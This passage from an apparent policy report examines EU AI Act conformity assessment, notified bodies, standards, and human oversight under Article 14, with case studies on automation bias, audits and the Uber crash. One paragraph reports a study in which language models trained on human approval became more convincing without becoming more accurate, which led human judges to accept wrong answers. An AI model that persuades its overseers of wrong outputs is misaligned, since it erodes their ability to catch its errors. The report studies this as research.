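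"Sole responsibility" means the company remains liable even if the notified body made a mistake. The certificate shows that an assessor examined the company's procedures and evidence and found them adequate at the time. AI Act certificates last at most five years for products and four for Annex III systems. A certificate doesn't rank the software against its competitors or guarantee that it will reach 90% sensitivity on a hospital's own patients.

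### High-risk products that need no notified body

AI in a product is high-risk only if sector law requires a third party to assess that product. Some sector laws require this assessment unless the manufacturer has followed harmonised standards, so some products with high-risk AI can go on sale without a notified body assessing them.

Suppose a ride-on toy car uses AI to stop in front of obstacles. Under toy law, the manufacturer can do its own assessment of the car if it has applied harmonised standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements. Otherwise a notified body must examine a specimen. Recital 20 of the 2026 amendment confirms that manufacturers keep the option of self-assessment when a toy contains high-risk AI. But Article 43(3) allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for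 high-risk systems, so a manufacturer that has applied only the toy standards still needs a notified body.

Sector law can also keep a dangerous product out of the high-risk category. Jacobs and colleagues point to custom-made medical devices, most of which need no third-party assessment even in the higher risk classes. Diagnostic software made for one patient could therefore fall outside the AI Act's high-risk requirements, although a mistake might kill that patient. Machinery law, by contrast, requires a third party to assess machine-learning systems with self-evolving behaviour that perform safety functions.

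### One harmonised standard so far

European standards bodies adopted the first standard for the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management, on 12 July 2026. The Commission then cited it in the Official Journal. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks new regulation, the standard took legal effect on 14 October. At that time, it was the only harmonised standard for the Act.

A provider that follows EN 18286 is presumed to conform to the parts of Article 17 that the standard covers. As the European Commission explains, this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. An authority that thinks a company's data procedures are inadequate has to show why.

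Companies that certify management systems already offer certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. The Commission asked for a new standard because the aims and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 don't match those of the quality management system in the Act. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may have useful procedures, but the certificate gives it no presumption of conformity.

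EN 18286 covers one of the ten areas in which the Commission requested standards, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* exaggerates when it promises that the standard "changes everything". Under Article 43, providers of biometric systems can choose internal control only if they have applied standards for the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, such as those on risk management, data and human oversight. The toy maker's option has the same condition. EN 18286 covers Article 17, which is in Section 3, so it doesn't help with either. If the high-risk rules applied today, all providers of biometric systems and all toy makers that use high-risk AI would need an outside assessment, unless the Commission wrote common specifications.

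Because the standards are delayed, companies have less guidance, but more of them would also have to submit to an independent check. Fewer products will need one once the remaining standards arrive.

### Finding enough assessors

A shortage of assessors has already delayed certification under EU medical device law. When the current regulation began to apply in May 2021, member states had designated only about 20 notified bodies under it. Manufacturers waited so long for certificates that in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for older devices to as late as 2028.

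To avoid a similar queue for AI, the European Union temporarily allows notified bodies that already assess lifts or medical devices to check whether these products also meet the AI Act's requirements. An authority must first have checked the body's independence, integrity and competence under certain provisions of the Act, which require enough staff who know about AI. The body must apply for its own designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, 18 months after the amendment came into force.

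The transitional arrangement is less useful than it appears, because the product rules start only in August 2028. The amendment is also unclear about whether bodies that apply on time but are still waiting for a decision in February can keep assessing AI. A recital lets them do so for 18 months, which suggests that they must then stop. But the article sets only a deadline for applying, and articles take precedence over recitals, so these bodies can probably continue.

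Designation codes now define which systems a body may assess. One set identifies the product law or biometric use, and another identifies the technology. The scan software would need a body with code AIP 0111 for medical devices and code AIH 0204 for systems that process images and video. A body that knows medical devices but has never tested image recognition shouldn't get the second code. Generative AI has its own code, while agentic AI falls under one for "other emerging AI technologies".

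The amendment also lets a body that works under several product laws apply once for all of them, and it allows a joint application under the AI Act and a sector law if the sector law provides for one. These changes should reduce paperwork, but they don't increase the number of trained assessors.

### Medical devices under two laws

The maker of the scan software has to satisfy both medical device law and the AI Act, although it can use one quality system, one technical file and one assessment. The medical device industry thinks this is still too much. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices from Section A of Annex I to Section B. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, very little of the AI Act would then apply to them.

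In *Medical AI at Risk* (March 2026), the campaign group Health Action International opposed similar amendments in the European Parliament, under which AI medical devices would keep the label "high-risk" but lose the meaningful duties that go with it. The group didn't think copying the AI Act's requirements into device law would close the gap.

The campaigners succeeded. MedTech Europe, the device industry's association, reports that Parliament wanted full integration into sector law, but the Council's position prevailed and devices stayed under both laws. The association now sees the separate revision of device law as the way to change this. Parliament's health committee has set out its position on that revision, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* ("EU plans simpler approval of medical devices"). The TÜV-Verband, which represents German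 testing companies, warned that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, but the warning still deserves an answer.

The Commission can limit AI Act duties that duplicate sector law, though Parliament or the Council can block such a decision. This compromise seems better than moving whole sectors, because the Commission must identify the duplicated rule. Medical device law, for example, has detailed requirements for clinical evidence but much less on bias in training data. By August 2027 the Commission must also publish guidelines on combining the two laws' risk and quality systems.

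### When a certified system changes

A certificate covers the system the assessor examined, but AI providers often update their products. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider didn't plan in the initial assessment and that affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

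The American regulator, the FDA, has a similar arrangement. Since December 2022, the law has allowed it to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what risks they carry. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. The table compares the two systems for three changes to the scan software.

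| Change | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly retraining within planned limits | No new assessment | No new application |
| Unplanned lowering of the alarm threshold | Notified body decides whether to supplement the certificate or start a new assessment | Manufacturer must work out whether the change needs a new application |
| Use on children | New assessment, because the intended purpose changes | New application |

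The yearly retraining of the scan software should not require a new conformity assessment, because the definition of a substantial modification excludes changes the company planned and documented at the start. The express exemption for planned changes in Article 43(4) doesn't apply, since it covers only systems that "continue to learn" after sale. The scan software doesn't learn in the hospital; the company retrains it and sends out a new version. The Commission intends to publish guidelines on substantial modification, according to a document on IPEX, a platform on which EU parliaments exchange documents.

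A plan protects patients only if its limits are strict. If the company promises only that each new version's sensitivity will be at most one percentage point below the previous version's, five updates could lower sensitivity from 90% to 85%. The software would then miss 150 cancers a year instead of 100, even though every update had followed the plan. A fixed pass mark prevents this. For example, the company could promise that each new version will find at least 441 of 500 cancers in a test, which is enough to support a minimum sensitivity of 85%. It would also need new test scans from time to time, because developers who keep reusing the same scans gradually fit the software to them.

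A notified body examines the scan software's plan before the software is sold. A company that sells hiring software writes its own plan and approves it under internal control. This gives it a strong incentive to set wide limits, because it may then never have to repeat the assessment.

### How automated vehicles get approval

Vehicle law gives public authorities a larger role. Under a UN agreement from 1958, a national authority approves a type of vehicle before sale, and the other countries that apply the same UN regulation accept the approval. The authority often relies on private testing companies, but it grants the approval itself and can withdraw it. The United States isn't a party to this agreement. It lets car makers certify their own vehicles and relies mainly on recalls to correct problems.

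UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, was the first binding international rule for cars that drive themselves while the driver does something else. At first it covered only lane keeping on motorways at up to 60 km/h, but a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. The approval authority or its testing company audits the manufacturer's safety management, examines the design and tests the car on tracks and public roads. A separate EU regulation of 2022 covers fully automated vehicles but limits each type to 1,500 new vehicles a year.

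These rules work for functions that engineers can describe in advance. In January 2026, a UN working group finished draft rules for automated driving in general and sent them to the UN's main forum on vehicle regulation, which planned to vote in June. The drafts require a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, along with audits, tests and reports on performance in traffic. One version is for countries where the government approves vehicles, and the other is for countries where manufacturers certify their own, such as the United States.

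The scan software's provider must produce similar evidence, but no public authority will approve the software before it is sold. Vehicle law still lacks the AI Act's requirements, and Jacobs and colleagues note that there is no timetable for adding them. Software also has no equivalent of the 1,500-vehicle limit, although selling a new product to ten hospitals before selling it to a thousand would similarly limit the damage from an undiscovered fault.

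### The case for self-assessment

Legislators chose internal control for most Annex III systems partly because outside certifiers had little experience with them. A notified body that has spent decades testing pressure vessels may know nothing about discrimination in hiring, and its certificate could give employers false confidence. Outside assessment is also slow and expensive, which is hardest on small companies. The provider knows its system best, and authorities can still demand its documents and fine it afterwards.

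That last safeguard works best when failures are visible. If a lift door crushes someone's hand, the victim complains and an inspector examines the door. Rejected job applicants seldom have such clear grounds for a complaint, so authorities may have no reason to ask for the file. The AI Act therefore relies most on self-assessment in the areas where this safeguard is weakest. The argument about inexperienced certifiers was reasonable for the first few years, but it weakens as certifiers learn, and the Commission should then use its power to require outside assessment.

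A related objection to private standard-setting is that the people who write the standards may work for companies that must follow them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards and that the public can't find out whom the experts work for. In a 2016 case about building materials, the EU Court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. The group argues that the people who draft them should therefore meet the same openness requirements as other lawmakers.

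In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission described standard-setting as private, market-driven work based on consensus. Seven Commission officials were registered as observers on the AI committee, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. Before citing a standard, the Commission checks whether the standard fulfils the law's requirements. Parliament or a member state can object afterwards.

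These controls can catch a standard that contradicts the Act. They are less useful when the Act leaves a question open, because the Commission accepts that it has no power to intervene in technical content if the legal objectives are met. For example, what counts as an adequate bias test is both a technical and a political question. The Commission also told the campaigners that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. Publishing the affiliations would take little effort, and there seems to be no good reason to keep them secret.

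### Two failures of delegated checking

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants with a CE mark while filling many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system. It visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then at least 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

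A German patient sued the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, which said that PIP had deceived it too. In 2017 the EU Court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or inspect business records. They had to act only if there was evidence that a device might not comply. PIP's invoices could have revealed that it was buying too little of the approved gel, but TÜV Rheinland was not required to check them. In 2021, however, a French appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

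Current device law requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years, and this rule covers the scan software. Annex VII of the AI Act requires only "periodic" audits, so a company that sells face recognition may know when the assessors are coming. A software company could commit a fraud like PIP's by showing the assessor one version and selling another. This would be easier to detect than industrial silicone, because an assessor can compare digital fingerprints of the two versions. But if the software runs on the provider's own servers, the customer has no copy to compare.

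The Boeing 737 MAX was a different kind of failure. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees check the company's aircraft on its behalf. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Key FAA staff didn't learn of the change and kept assessing the weaker version. Faulty sensor readings later set off MCAS on two planes, which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019 respectively, killing 346 people.

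In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who did checks for the FAA said they perceived undue pressure. The FAA had more legal power than any notified body, and the people doing the checks understood the aircraft well. But their employer wanted the plane finished, and the assessment hadn't been updated as the design changed. An AI provider could accidentally create the same problem by retraining its model after the notified body's tests.

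Who pays the assessor also matters. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lottery, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories polluted less.

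Under the AI Act, providers choose their notified body and pay it. European notified bodies face stricter supervision than the Indian auditors did, so the effect may be smaller, but a body that fails too many applicants will still lose customers. The rule against applying to two bodies at once prevents only the simplest form of shopping around. Assigning assessors at random would be much more effective, and governments could try it for face recognition, where there are few providers.

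### Evaluators inside AI companies

The largest AI developers have begun to let outsiders examine their models from within, although no law requires it. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These arrangements are separate from the audits promised in the White House accord.

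| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI | Notified body under Annex VII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor | Documents and, where relevant, data; model only as a last resort |
| Who chooses the assessor | Company | Company | Company, from those a government has designated |
| Publication | Company can't veto reports but can require narrow redactions | Assessors publish independently; company can redact confidential information and request delays | No duty to publish the full assessment |
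| Power to stop a release | None announced | None announced | Can refuse the certificate |

METR's access at Anthropic seems to be the widest. Someone who can read internal discussions may notice a problem that the company never thought to include in a test plan. Anthropic's other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. The four organisations in OpenAI's arrangement use different methods, so they are less likely to miss the same problem, but an agreed scope can leave out the most worrying question. Delaying a report until after the model's release can matter as much as redacting it.

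Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Their access is similar, but a bank examiner works for the state, and the bank can't choose someone else. METR's influence depends on publishing what it finds and on the company's fear of looking bad. A notified body, by contrast, can keep a product off the market, but the public may never read its reasons.

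## Human oversight: what it requires and how well people do it

A notified body can examine the lung-scan software before sale, but it never sees the scans the software later gets wrong. In the hospital, a radiologist is usually the last person to check a patient's result. The AI Act relies on such people for human oversight, which under Article 14 should prevent or minimise risks, "in particular where such risks persist despite the application of other requirements".

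### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to supply the system so that the people who oversee it can do five things. It doesn't require a person to approve every output. The table lists the five abilities and adds possible measures for the scan software.

| The overseer can | The provider could build in | The hospital could add |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | A chart of the share of scans flagged each week | A named person who reads the chart |
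| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | A screen that hides the result until the radiologist has recorded a first opinion | Enough time for each scan |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | A note that about 15 in 100 flagged patients have cancer | A figure recalculated for its own patients |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output | A "Dismiss" button | A rule that radiologists need no permission to press it |
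| (e) Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | An off switch | Enough staff to read every scan without the software |

Stopping a system isn't always safe. If the hospital switches off the scan software, radiologists can read scans as they did before. But a patient with an insulin pump, one of two examples in AESIA's (2025) guide to Article 14, may need insulin while the AI is off. A safe state for the pump might be a fixed dose that a doctor has set in advance.

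Ability (b) is legally unusual because it names a cognitive bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU law that does so, and they found nothing in the Act's history to explain why legislators chose only this bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat the provision as a duty to notify, which one sentence in the instructions could satisfy. They argue for a stricter reading that would require measures that make automation bias less likely. Article 14(1) supports this reading because it requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", but paragraph 4(b) mentions only awareness.

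Warnings can also make people trust a system too little. A radiologist who has read a lot about the software's failures may start dismissing its correct flags, and the patients concerned then lose the benefit of the software.

### What the deployer has to contribute

A provider can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The text of Article 26(2) on the European Commission's page requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

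Each of these conditions can fail separately. A junior doctor who must ask a consultant before dismissing a flag lacks authority, while a consultant with 90 seconds per scan has authority but not enough support. The Act sets no staffing ratio or minimum time, and Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

Deployers must also act on what their overseers find. If a hospital has reason to think the software presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform both the authority and the provider or distributor.

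Laux and Ruschemeier think the Act divides these responsibilities badly. The research they review links automation bias to tiredness, workload, time pressure, training, accountability and screen design. The provider controls the screen and the instructions and the hospital controls most of the other factors, but only the provider has an express duty concerning automation bias. An authority could still use Article 26(2) against a hospital that overloads its radiologists, because people without enough time hardly have the support it requires.

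Proving a breach would be difficult. One wrong decision doesn't establish automation bias, since a radiologist might have made the same mistake without the software. In hiring, there may be no correct answer to compare the decision with.

An authority will probably start with documents. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (November 2026) turns Article 14 of the AI Act into questions such as who is responsible for oversight, which anomalies the system must report to that person, and whether the provider built in mandatory steps for human intervention. These questions are useful, but an employer could answer all of them well and still have recruiters who approve everything. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that checklists may not achieve the Act's aim of reducing risk, and that nobody can write a complete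 one. Testing real overseers on cases with known errors would provide better evidence.

### Two people for biometric identification

Under Article 14(5), a stadium whose cameras search a crowd for banned fans would need two competent people to confirm each match separately before acting on it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only verify a claimed identity, such as a passport gate.

Suppose the system produces 100 false matches in a season, and each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of the false matches they see. With one reviewer, the stadium would stop ten innocent people. Adding a second reviewer whose errors are independent would reduce that to one, but the stadium would also miss more true matches. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of true matches, the stadium would miss five of every 100 with one reviewer and nearly ten with two.

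This result depends on the two reviewers working separately. A second reviewer who sees that a colleague has already confirmed the match may just agree, and the stadium could still stop ten people. Even reviewers who work separately may make the same mistake if both see the same blurred photograph.

EU or national lawmakers who consider the double check disproportionate can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities from it. A false match can do the most damage in these uses. Police searching recorded footage must still follow a weaker rule, which bars them from making a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. One officer's confirmation would probably satisfy this rule.

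### The weaker duty on AI literacy

Article 4 covers AI literacy, the knowledge and skills people need to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks. It applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems, including ordinary chatbots. The original version required companies to do their best to ensure their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July 2026 they have only had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and are expressly not required to guarantee any particular level.

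The European Union explained in a recital that strict obligations didn't suit every company and were a particular burden on small ones. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Commission originally wanted to drop the duty on companies altogether, but that Parliament opposed this.

According to *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the article does not require companies to have a standard course, a certificate or an AI officer. The regulator still recommends keeping records of training, because a company whose untrained staff cause harm may have breached its duty of care.

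This change should matter less for high-risk systems. A hospital that uses the scan software will still need competent and trained overseers once Article 26(2) applies. The Act requires only the weaker effort until then, and permanently for systems outside the high-risk category.

### How data protection law differs

The GDPR's limits on *solely* automated decisions depend on whether a person took part in the decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act concerns whether a person can correct the system. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) compare the first role to a gate that lets nothing through until someone opens it, and the second to a switch on a system that keeps running until someone intervenes.

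| Arrangement at a bank | Role | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk must approve every loan refusal but can't tell when the model is wrong | Gate | Weak oversight under Article 14 |
| The model sends refusals itself, and a trained analyst can stop it at any time | Switch | Most refusals are solely automated under the GDPR |

After the EU Court's 2023 SCHUFA ruling, decisions may still fall under the GDPR even if a clerk signs every refusal, and the signature shouldn't satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act either. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) points to a similar position in the Commission's draft guidelines on the exemption from the Act's high-risk category. Under the draft, a provider can't avoid that category by adding a person who can't overturn the output.

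*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) is named after the practice of advertising a "human in the loop" without explaining what that person does or whether it helps. The paper compares this practice to greenwashing. Companies have a legal as well as a commercial reason to do it, because many rights under the GDPR apply only to solely automated decisions.

### The draft standard on oversight

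CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, appeared on 7 August 2026, and its German consultation closed on 7 October. According to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, in any sector. It divides oversight measures into three categories:

| Category | Example | Main weakness |
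|---|---|---|
| Retrospective review | A senior radiologist rereads some of last month's cleared scans | The harm may already have happened |
| Alert-triggered intervention | The software asks for help when a scan is blurred | A failure that triggers no alert goes unnoticed |
| Continuous monitoring | An operator watches a robot and can stop it | Attention fades when little goes wrong |

The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) considers oversight during operation potentially the most effective kind, because a person can still step in before an output has consequences. Whether this works depends on timing, and the draft has a clause on the "reaction timeframe". An overseer has to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act before the harm occurs. A radiologist usually has hours or days. A worker who sees a robot arm swing towards a colleague may have half a second,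 which is too little time for a stop button to help.

Another clause in the draft covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. A provider could then use automatic limits, such as a light beam that stops the robot, and have people review its record afterwards. This follows the usual order in product safety, which puts design before instructions. Further clauses deal with overloaded overseers, conflicts, and the limits on residual risk when a provider leaves a measure to the deployer.

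The CEN-CENELEC draft treats awareness of automation bias and testing for it as separate matters. A simple test for automation bias with the scan software would use scans with tumours that the software had wrongly cleared. Half of the radiologists would see the software's result and half would not. If those without it found 60% of the tumours and those with it found 40%, seeing the result would be causing radiologists to miss 20 more of every 100 such tumours.

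Hospitals could also run such tests during normal work. AESIA's guide lists "forced error" as a measure for awareness, and airport security has long used a version of this. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage and records whether the screener notices. A hospital would need to remove the planted scans from its records immediately afterwards, so that nobody treats a patient for a tumour they don't have.

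The draft's clauses on biometric identification cover keeping the two reviewers independent and technically preventing the use of an unreviewed match. If CEN and CENELEC keep them, assessors will have something more definite to check than the word "separately".

### Reviewing the scan software's alarms

At its original alarm threshold, the scan software flags 5,850 of 100,000 scans and clears the other 94,150. A radiologist who oversees it by reviewing only the flagged scans can remove false alarms but can't find any of the 100 cancers the software missed, because they are all among the cleared scans.

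Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose they correctly dismiss 90% of the 4,950 false alarms but wrongly dismiss 5% of the 900 correct alarms. They would spare 4,455 healthy patients further tests but miss 45 more cancers.

Auditing a random 2% of the cleared scans would help only slightly. The sample of 1,883 scans would contain about two of the 100 missed cancers, so about 98 would remain even if the auditors found every cancer in the sample. There is a 13% chance that the sample would contain none of the missed cancers.

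The last row of the next table assumes that radiologists also read all the cleared scans and find 60% of the cancers in them, as in the provider's risk file.

| Oversight | Scans people read | Cancers found | Cancers missed | False alarms that lead to more tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 900 | 100 | 4,950 |
| Review of flags | 5,850 | 855 | 145 | 495 |
| Review of flags and 2% audit | 7,733 | 857 | 143 | At least 495 |
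| Review of every scan | 100,000 | 915 | 85 | At least 495 |

Reviewing only the flags therefore increases the main danger, missed cancers, so it is the wrong measure for a hospital that wants to prevent them. It may still be the right choice for some patients, since 63% of those sent for tests would have cancer instead of 15%, and fewer healthy people would undergo a biopsy.

The hospital could find more missed cancers by auditing more scans from older patients. Patients aged 75 and over account for 60 of the missed cancers but only 18,092 of the cleared scans. If the auditors read 1,883 scans from this group alone, they could expect to find six cancers instead of two. They would learn nothing about younger patients, so the hospital might split the audit between this group and a sample of patients of all ages.

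Who does the audit also matters. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish the people who use a system from those who oversee its use. In their radiology example, a senior radiologist audits decisions and safety officers watch for gradual changes in the AI. In a small hospital, one radiologist may have to do all of this and so check their own earlier decisions.

### How well people oversee AI

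Most policies on human oversight assume that people can oversee algorithms. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) compared 41 policies with research on how people use algorithms and found that people are mostly unable to perform the functions these policies give them. As Wilson and colleagues recount, Green also argued that the policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm. He wanted agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they use an algorithm. Article 14 comes closer to this than many older policies, since the provider must show its oversight measures to an assessor or keep them on file, but it doesn't expressly require an experiment with overseers.

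The largest body of evidence comes from a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered a small difference.

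The results behind the average differed according to whether people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment on recognising birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. People who were better than the AI could tell when to overrule it, while those who were worse mostly replaced correct answers with wrong ones. Combinations also did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as text, than on decisions.

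The meta-analysis is evidence against assuming that a person will always improve the system's decisions, but not against giving doctors AI, because people working with AI usually did better than people working alone. The experiments also measured average accuracy, whereas oversight is often meant to prevent a rare disaster, so an overseer who slightly lowers the average could still be worth having. Few of the experiments told participants after each case whether they had been right, so they had little chance to learn.

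**Hiring and lending.** The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals prevent discrimination by an AI (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). The 1,411 participants worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of real applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants had earlier done sums or played a game that involved paying back money, and participants earned more if the applicant they chose had done well.

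The researchers divided the participants into three groups of roughly equal size. One group decided alone, one received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and one received recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. Participants who had an AI knew which kind it was, and the researchers warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

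Participants followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. Human oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic AI, and the fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. German and Italian participants tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and some participants overrode the fair AI in line with such preferences, so decisions could still be biased when the AI was fair.

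The experiment is unusually relevant to Article 14(4)(b) because it tested informed professionals, and the warning didn't protect the applicants. But only a few euros were at stake, and no one could lose a job. The payments also gave participants a reason to follow whichever recommendation seemed more accurate. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, so the same conflict between incentives and fairness may arise in real workplaces. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

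A 2025 experiment at the University of Washington had a similar result with advice that appeared to come from a language model. The 528 participants selected job candidates. Without advice, they chose white and non-white candidates about equally often, but when the advice was severely biased, they followed it about 90% of the time. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that bias fell by only 13% when participants first took a test designed to detect unconscious bias.

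In medicine, expertise only partly protects people from automation bias. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with advice that supposedly came from an AI. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In another 2023 study, which Bauer cites, 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

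Training in AI may not be enough either. In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a course on using AI. All could consult a language model's advice, but for half of them the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on diagnosis, compared with 85% for the group whose advice had no errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it clearly didn't stop the errors from affecting the doctors' diagnoses. This is a reason to doubt that any AI literacy duty could replace well-designed oversight.

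Skills can also fade when people rely on a system. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. When doctors worked without the AI, the share of examinations in which they found at least one such growth fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not assign the AI at random, so something else may have caused the fall. If the effect is real, a hospital that makes its radiologists depend on software is gradually weakening their ability to correct the software's mistakes.

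**Language models.** Errors in fluent text can be particularly hard to spot. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) trained language models on human approval, a common method, and then gave people three to ten minutes to judge the answers. People accepted wrong answers to reading questions 24 percentage points more often after the models were trained this way, and wrong programs 18 points more often. The models had become more convincing but no better at the tasks. An overseer who judges only how sensible an output looks will miss such errors, so the employer should also give overseers a way to check the facts.

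### Where oversight helped

Some of the best results come from breast screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. The AI sorted the mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read each low-risk mammogram, and two read each high-risk one.

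Screening with AI found 29% more cancers than screening without it and required 44% fewer readings. The final results, published in January 2026, covered cancers that appeared between screenings, which the screening had often missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This difference may be due to chance, but the result makes it unlikely that reducing the number of readings harmed patients.

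A German study of 463,094 women provides more direct evidence on oversight. Nora Eisemann and colleagues (2025) let radiologists choose whether to use an AI that marked some mammograms as normal and warned them when they were about to clear one it rated highly suspicious. These warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists also caught mistakes by the AI. They sent some mammograms for further discussion even though the AI had marked them as normal, and 20 of the women involved turned out to have cancer.

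In both studies, the overseers were specialists who could judge a mammogram without the AI, and at least one specialist read each image. They also had time to act before a wrong result reached the patient. In the German study, the warning came only after the radiologist had formed a judgement, so it served as a second opinion. None of this applied to the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, who had to predict how well strangers would do at arithmetic.

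A more controlled experiment supports asking for an opinion first. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tried several ways of making 199 people think before they accepted an AI's suggestion, such as having them decide before seeing it. These methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but participants liked them less. Radiologists may likewise dislike the safest version of the scan software.

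MIT Sloan's account of the meta-analysis likewise identifies tasks that people do better than the AI as good candidates for combining the two. As AI improves, the overseer will know better on fewer tasks, and the remaining errors will be rarer and harder to notice. Bauer makes the related point that the overseer's ability decays when the system is good.

### When the overseer gets the blame

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary, but had been watching a television programme on a phone and looked up too late.

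According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) reconstruction, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software kept reclassifying her and wasn't designed to account for pedestrians outside crossings. It identified an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action to avoid false alarms, so the operator heard a warning only 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also disabled the car maker's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

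No one could have reacted to that warning, but an attentive operator would probably have seen Herzberg earlier. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. Uber had earlier reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one.

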